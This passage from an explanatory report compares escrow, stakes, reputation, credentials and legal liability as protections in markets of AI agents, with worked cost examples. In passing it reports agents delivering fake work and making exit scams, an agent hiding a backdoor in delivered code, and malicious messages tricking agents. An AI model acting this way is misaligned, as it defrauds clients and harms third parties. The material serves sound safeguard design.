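In three main runs of 24 rounds, about 42 per cent of transactions ended in a dispute, and the rate showed no sign of falling. Many disputes may have been justified, since a lot of the work was poor. Others were false, and the rate of false disputes did not fall within the 24 rounds. Buyers could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but struggled to judge work in between. For work that scored below half marks, quality and payment were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.16).

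Agents with a record of paying well tended to end up richer. They may have attracted better suppliers, or they may have paid well because they were rich enough to afford it.

Liu and colleagues then changed other features of the market, mostly with one run for each change. They did not test a deposit or a different guaranteed share of the price, so Diagon offers no direct evidence about stakes. It does show how some related rules can backfire:

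- *Revealing each agent's model family* greatly reduced trade between families. A more informative identity might therefore split a market into groups instead of helping clients choose better suppliers.
- *Telling agents to be honest* led to more disputes and lower pay for suppliers, apparently because honest buyers were more willing to mark down poor work. A rising dispute rate can therefore be a sign of better evaluation.
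- *Replacing unsuccessful agents faster* made most results worse. Normally, the market removed the poorest agent every six rounds and copied the richest one. In the harsher version, it did this to three agents every three rounds.

The last of these is the closest any of the experiments comes to having principals who drop agents that lose money. Such principals encourage whatever makes money under the market's rules. If buyers often underpay good work and reward mediocre work, the agents that survive may not be the honest ones. But there was only one run, so the result could also be due to chance.

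### How to test a stake and a reputation together

A better experiment would compare four markets that differ only in their rules: one with a stake, one with public ratings, one with both, and one with neither. Buyers should have too little money to buy everything, so that sellers with bad ratings lose sales, and nobody should know which round is the last. The comparison would show whether adding a stake makes reputation more or less effective.

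Detecting a drop of ten fakes would also take many more than five runs. In the ratings-only market of Lei and colleagues, the number of fakes had a standard deviation of 21.5 between runs, so a researcher would need about 70 runs of each market for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of that size.

The experiments with language models used GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 or mostly small and inexpensive models, and the main markets lasted 5 to 24 rounds. Real agents may run for months on stronger models, with more time to build a reputation and more chances to find loopholes. Repeating the four markets with models of different strengths would show whether better reasoning makes agents more responsive to penalties or just better at avoiding them.

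The sellers' instructions also described at least some of the incentives, but a deployed agent may never see the terms of its principal's stake. Researchers could hide the stake from the model and let a human or AI principal revise the agent's instructions after every ten jobs. If cheating fell only after the revisions, the stake would be changing the agent's behavior through the principal. If cheating fell only when the model could read the terms, a market would need to make sure agents see them before each job.

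## Which mechanism fits which job, and how can they be combined?

A market should choose its protections by how much an agent could gain from cheating, which may be far more than the price of the job. The text of Ethereum's ERC-8004 describes security "proportional to value at risk", with pizza orders at one end of the scale and medical diagnosis at the other. Other conditions matter too:

| Condition | What it favours | Reason |
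|---|---|---|
| The job is worth little | Reputation, or the client's own records | Escrow and evaluation can cost more than the job |
| The same parties deal often | Reputation | Future jobs are worth more than one fake |
| An evaluator can check the work reliably | Escrow and stakes | Few honest agents lose money by mistake |
| New identities are cheap | Escrow and stakes | A cheat can drop a bad rating but can't take back locked money |
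| Capital is expensive | Escrow and reputation | The client's payment replaces part of the stake |
| The harm may fall on outsiders | Liability, insurance and limits on what the agent can do | Outsiders hold no escrow and write no ratings |

These conditions often conflict. New names are easy to create in most agent markets, which favours stakes, but much of the work is hard to judge, which makes stakes risky for honest agents.

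### A one-cent data query

Suppose a client buys 1,000 exchange rates a day from one provider at a cent each. In data from Xiong and colleagues, the fee for posting one rating on the Base blockchain is more than a quarter of a cent. Paying an evaluator would cost far more.

The client's cheapest protection is to pay for each answer as it arrives and keep its own record of the provider. Each day, the client can mix in ten queries whose answers it already knows. If the provider invents a fifth of its answers, these tests have an 89 per cent chance of exposing it on the first day. If it invents one in a hundred, they have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it within 30 days. The tests cost ten cents a day and work as long as the provider can't recognise them. An exposed provider can come back under a new name, but the client can test it again in the same way.

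A client that needs only one answer can't do this, but it usually risks only a cent. It risks more when the answer feeds into a bigger decision. If the client uses the exchange rate to convert $10,000, a 1 per cent error costs $100. Buying the rate from three independent sources for three cents would protect the client better than any stake a one-cent provider could afford.

### A $500 coding task

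Suppose honest work on a $500 program costs the agent $300 and junk costs nothing. With payment in escrow and no stake, the client has to catch at least 60 per cent of junk so that the agent can't earn more by submitting it. Automatic tests and a $20 review might catch 80 per cent, which is enough. If they also wrongly fail 5 per cent of honest work, an honest agent's average profit falls from $200 to $175. With payment in advance, the same checks would require a stake of $400.

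Escrow therefore suits this job well, and ratings can help the client find an agent that knows the programming language. The main remaining risk is a fault that appears after the client releases the money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes an agent that completes the task but hides a way to break into the program later. The client could hold back $50 for two months, but that wouldn't deter an agent that could sell the access for $5,000.

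The victims of a break-in may also be people who use the program and have never heard of the agent, and the client may have given the agent five stars. If a program handles other people's data, the client should therefore have someone review the code for security and know who would be liable for a break-in.

### Control of a $1 million fund

An agent that manages $1 million for 2 per cent a year earns about $1,667 a month. If it could steal the whole fund, a $1 million stake would deter it, but if capital costs 1 per cent a month, that stake would cost $10,000 a month, six times the fee.

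Reputation isn't enough either. Even with no other costs, the agent's future profits are worth only about $167,000 today if it discounts them at 1 per cent a month. Each dollar of stake puts another dollar at risk, but it also costs the agent a cent a month, which reduces the value of those future profits by a dollar. With these numbers, no affordable combination of stake and reputation puts more than about $167,000 at risk.

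The client therefore has to reduce what the agent can steal. A bank or other custodian can hold the fund, let the agent trade only approved assets and require a person to approve withdrawals. If the agent can then take at most $20,000 before somebody stops it, a stake of that size costs $200 a month, or 12 per cent of the fee.

Such limits also help when the agent is honest. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, point out that a malicious message can trick a well-regarded agent into acting against its instructions. The attacker has no stake or reputation in the market to lose, but the agent's spending limit still applies. An agent can still lose money within its limits by making terrible trades in approved assets. For a fund of this size, the client should also want an identified principal with insurance.

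### Deposits that shrink as a record grows

Designs that combine mechanisms are meant to provide more protection per dollar of stake. Most are still proposals or single prototypes, according to the survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026).

The simplest design, used by Claw Earn, lowers an agent's deposit as its record improves. Suppose a market requires newcomers to deposit the full price of a job, and agents with fifty good jobs to deposit 10 per cent. Clients pay in advance. An agent completes fifty $10 forklift reports, earning $4 on each, and then accepts the $500 coding task with a $50 deposit.

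If the agent delivers nothing, it keeps the $500 and loses the deposit, for a gain of $450. If it does the work, it earns $200 and keeps its forklift business, which is worth another $76 with a discount factor of 0.95. The exit scam therefore pays $174 more than doing the work. Building the record cost the agent nothing, because it made $200 while doing so. To prevent the theft, the deposit on the coding task would have to be at least $224, or 45 per cent of the price.

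For another $10 report, by contrast, the 10 per cent deposit is more than enough. The agent would gain $9 by delivering nothing, while honest work and the future business it brings are worth $80. The discount should therefore apply only to jobs of a size the agent has already handled. It should also depend on the total value of the agent's unfinished jobs.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar ladder, in which low-trust agents face mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while those with high reputations work with little intervention. They note that an agent could inflate its reputation by taking only simple, low-risk tasks. Raising the cap gradually would be safer than removing it.

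### Changing the chance of being slashed

*TRUST* uses reputation to adjust the chance of slashing. The scheme covers human auditors who vote on whether steps in an AI system's reasoning are sound. Each auditor has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1. After every vote, the system multiplies *r* by 0.9 and adds 0.1 if the auditor agreed with the consensus. An auditor who disagreed loses money with probability

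*p* = *p*ₘᵢₙ + (*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*ₘᵢₙ)(1 − *r*).

In the paper's example, an auditor with no reputation faces a 50 per cent chance of slashing after a wrong vote, and one with a perfect reputation faces a 35 per cent chance. The example first sets the minimum at 20 per cent, but raises it because 20 per cent does not meet the paper's own condition for ensuring that malicious auditors lose money.

A correct vote earns 6 units and a slashing costs 8. If a unit is worth a dollar and an honest auditor is wrong 30 per cent of the time, honest voting earns a fully trusted auditor $3.36 per vote on average. A deliberately wrong vote costs the same auditor $2.80. A bribe therefore has to exceed the sum of these, $6.16, plus about 25 cents for the damage to later earnings. For an auditor with no reputation, the bribe has to exceed $7 plus the same 25 cents. The formula reduces the penalty for reliable auditors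 who make mistakes, but it also slightly reduces the bribe needed to corrupt the most trusted ones.

A market that applied this formula to agents would need larger stakes. When clients pay in advance and catch half the fakes, a $12 stake deters a fake forklift report if an agent that is caught always loses its stake. If a trusted agent had only a 35 per cent chance of losing its stake after being caught, the stake would have to be about $34, unless the fear of losing future business made up the difference.

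### A limit on what reputation can unlock

*AgentValve*, a payment system for agent markets, measures trust in money. Suppose a client trusts a reviewer up to $30 and the reviewer trusts a provider up to $20. The client can then pay the provider up to $20 along this route. A payment works as follows:

1. The client finds a route with enough unused trust. For a $15 payment, both links need at least $15.
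2. A smart contract checks the route, pays the provider at once and reserves $15 on each link. Until the client gives feedback, only $15 and $5 remain for other payments.
3. If the client is satisfied, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds $15 of direct trust from the client to the provider.
4. If the client complains, the reserved $15 disappears from both links for good.
5. If the client says nothing before a deadline, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds none.

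The client doesn't get its money back after a complaint, so the system limits losses without compensating anyone. At any moment, honest agents can lose at most the total trust on their links to dishonest agents. With two such links of $10 each, the limit is $20. As under the maximum flow rule, fake identities can't raise the limit, because payments to them still have to cross those two links.

A newcomer can get its first trust from one of several founding agents, called TrustRoots, by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust. A principal that wants $5 of trust for each of a thousand fake providers therefore has to spend $5,000.

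The limit was tested on a network of 1,055 agents built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. The possible loss stayed at the limit even with up to 10,000 fake identities attached to parts of the network. Under two simpler rules, which added up positive ratings or sales from every identity, the possible loss grew 10,000-fold. The test confirms that the software follows the mathematics, but it doesn't show how real attackers or clients would behave.

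This protection may also stop many honest payments from going through. On the Ethereum network, the researchers tried 100 payments of up to about $12 each. For 44 of them, no route had enough trust between the two parties, and only 50 went through even with the loosest limits on route length. Nearly all payments went through on larger artificial networks with more links. A payment over a single direct link costs 4 to 21 cents in fees, which is trivial for a $500 task but at least four times the price of a one-cent query.

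The limit also applies only at a given moment, and it rises with every sale that an honest client rates well. Fifty good $10 reports could add $500 of trust, the amount stolen in the exit scam above. The paper also acknowledges that if clients don't notice a fake before the deadline, the contract restores the trust and the provider can cheat them again. Malicious buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by complaining about good work. If routes can have up to ten links, these buyers can destroy at most $9 of trust for each dollar they have paid to honest agents.

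### Ratings backed by money

Xiong and colleagues suggest that a market weight each rating by how much the reviewer has paid. That stops a stranger from posting praise for a fraction of a cent, but a principal can still hire its own agent, praise it, and lose only the market's fee.

AgentValve avoids this by giving no weight to payments among agents that honest participants don't already trust. A stake on each rating would also deter it, but this makes more sense for professional reviewers whose ratings affect many sales than for the buyer of a $10 report.

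### The case for layers

Hu and Rong compare six ways for one agent to trust another:

| Model | What the client relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party | It may be out of date, and the issuer may be careless |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what a program did | A harmful plan can be carried out correctly |
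| Stake | Money the agent can lose | Somebody has to detect the fault |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier clients | It builds slowly and invites fake reviews |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | It makes the agent less useful |

They conclude that no single mechanism is sufficient and propose four tiers of safeguards. Agents that only read public information can rely on claims and credentials. Small, reversible payments also require a small refundable bond and a minimum reputation. High-stakes actions require proofs, tight permissions and a stake or insurance sized to the worst possible loss. Life-critical work also requires human approval and a legally responsible organisation.

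In this scheme, reputation is "never a single gate". It can affect an agent's ranking or how often the market audits it, but an agent with a good record must still undergo every safety check. This is a sensible way to guard against exit scams. Hu and Rong also recommend putting an agent on probation again after a major model update.

The comparison is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how much protection each layer adds. Errors also accumulate across layers. If an agent must pass four independent checks that each wrongly reject 5 per cent of honest agents, about 19 per cent of honest agents will fail at least one. As the $1 million fund shows, a stake sized to the worst loss is unaffordable unless constraints reduce that loss first.

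### Reputation and credentials at the centre

Tomašev and colleagues call trust and reputation mechanisms the foundation of large-scale delegation. They define reputation as an agent's public history and trust as a private threshold that each client sets for a particular job. An agent with an excellent reputation for translation may still fall short of a client's threshold for managing a fund.

When work is hard to verify, the provider backs its reputation with a stake held in escrow. The contract treats the work as acceptable unless the client posts a matching bond and challenges the work before the deadline. A panel of people or AI agents then settles any dispute that a program can't. If an error is found after the deadline, the provider keeps the money but its reputation falls.

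The framework also covers subcontracting. If a client hires agent B and B hires agent C, B answers to the client for C's mistakes and has to recover the loss from C. In a long chain, an agent at a set point must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for new authority.

*Virtual Agent Economies*, also from Google DeepMind, proposes replacing a single score with a collection of signed credentials. For example, a marketplace might sign a statement that an agent completed a sale, and the agent could keep that statement and show it to later clients. Each client can check the signature and decide whether to trust the marketplace. Regulators could revoke credentials, and the paper raises the possibility of making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents.

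An agent that keeps its own credentials can show the good ones and hide the bad. A public list of failures would fix this, but would also expose details of clients' business. The proposal gives considerable power to whoever issues and revokes credentials, especially if unregistered agents can't legally trade. A dominant marketplace could use that power to exclude a rival's agents.

### Money at risk from anonymous agents

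Many builders of staking systems argue that only money at risk can bind an agent whose principal is unknown. *Agent-to-Agent Trust*, a forum post about the Intuition project, where people back their judgements with stakes, says "you can't fake skin in the game". There is good reason for this view because, as Gatta and colleagues argue, reputation alone may fail to discipline an agent that can easily replace its identity.

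Anonymous sellers can have a lot to lose even without a stake. Sellers on the darknet market Evolution, for example, had to rebuild their ratings after it closed. Stakes are most useful where a new identity is easy to get and a reputation is quick to rebuild.

The main objection to stakes is that they exclude honest people who are short of cash and can give the rich more say over whom others trust. The Intuition post lists among its project's open problems this concentration of power and the difficulty newcomers face. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety may become a "luxury good" for clients if strong checks are expensive, so they propose a minimum level of protection for everyone and mandatory checks for financial and health tasks.

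### A verified person or firm behind every agent

Another approach is to require a verified and legally liable person or firm behind every agent. In *Identity Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) argue that companies are adopting agent payments without the trust infrastructure that markets have long depended on. Fisher runs the technology vendor Integra Ledger and McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association, and both organisations could benefit from demand for such infrastructure.

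Legal liability can reach everything a principal owns, not just the stake that slashing can take. It can also protect outsiders, who may be able to sue even though they never hired the agent. If liability worked reliably, stakes and ratings would be useful mainly for small claims and for choosing among honest providers. Liability would suit the $1 million fund best, because the possible loss is large enough to justify a lawsuit.

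For smaller jobs, where a lawsuit is rarely worthwhile, requiring identification may do more harm than good. A person without accepted identity documents couldn't sell even a $10 report. A registry that links every agent to a legal name could also reveal what people buy, whom they work for and which medical or political questions they ask. Friedman and Resnick's blind signatures would protect privacy better, but a client couldn't sue a principal whose name nobody can recover.

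As a compromise, Hu and Rong suggest letting agents use pseudonyms for low-risk work but requiring a legal identity, or a pseudonym that still allows legal recourse, for high-risk work. Whoever runs the registry could still shut a principal out of the market by mistake or under political pressure. Several competing registries would reduce that power, but a cheat banned by one might join another.

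Borders weaken liability further. A client in Britain may know which company controls an agent and still be unable to collect if that company's assets are in a country whose courts won't enforce a British judgment. The client could require the company to have insurance from an insurer the client can sue in Britain. The insurer would then have to pursue the company abroad, and would probably charge the most to companies from countries where that is difficult, however honest they are.
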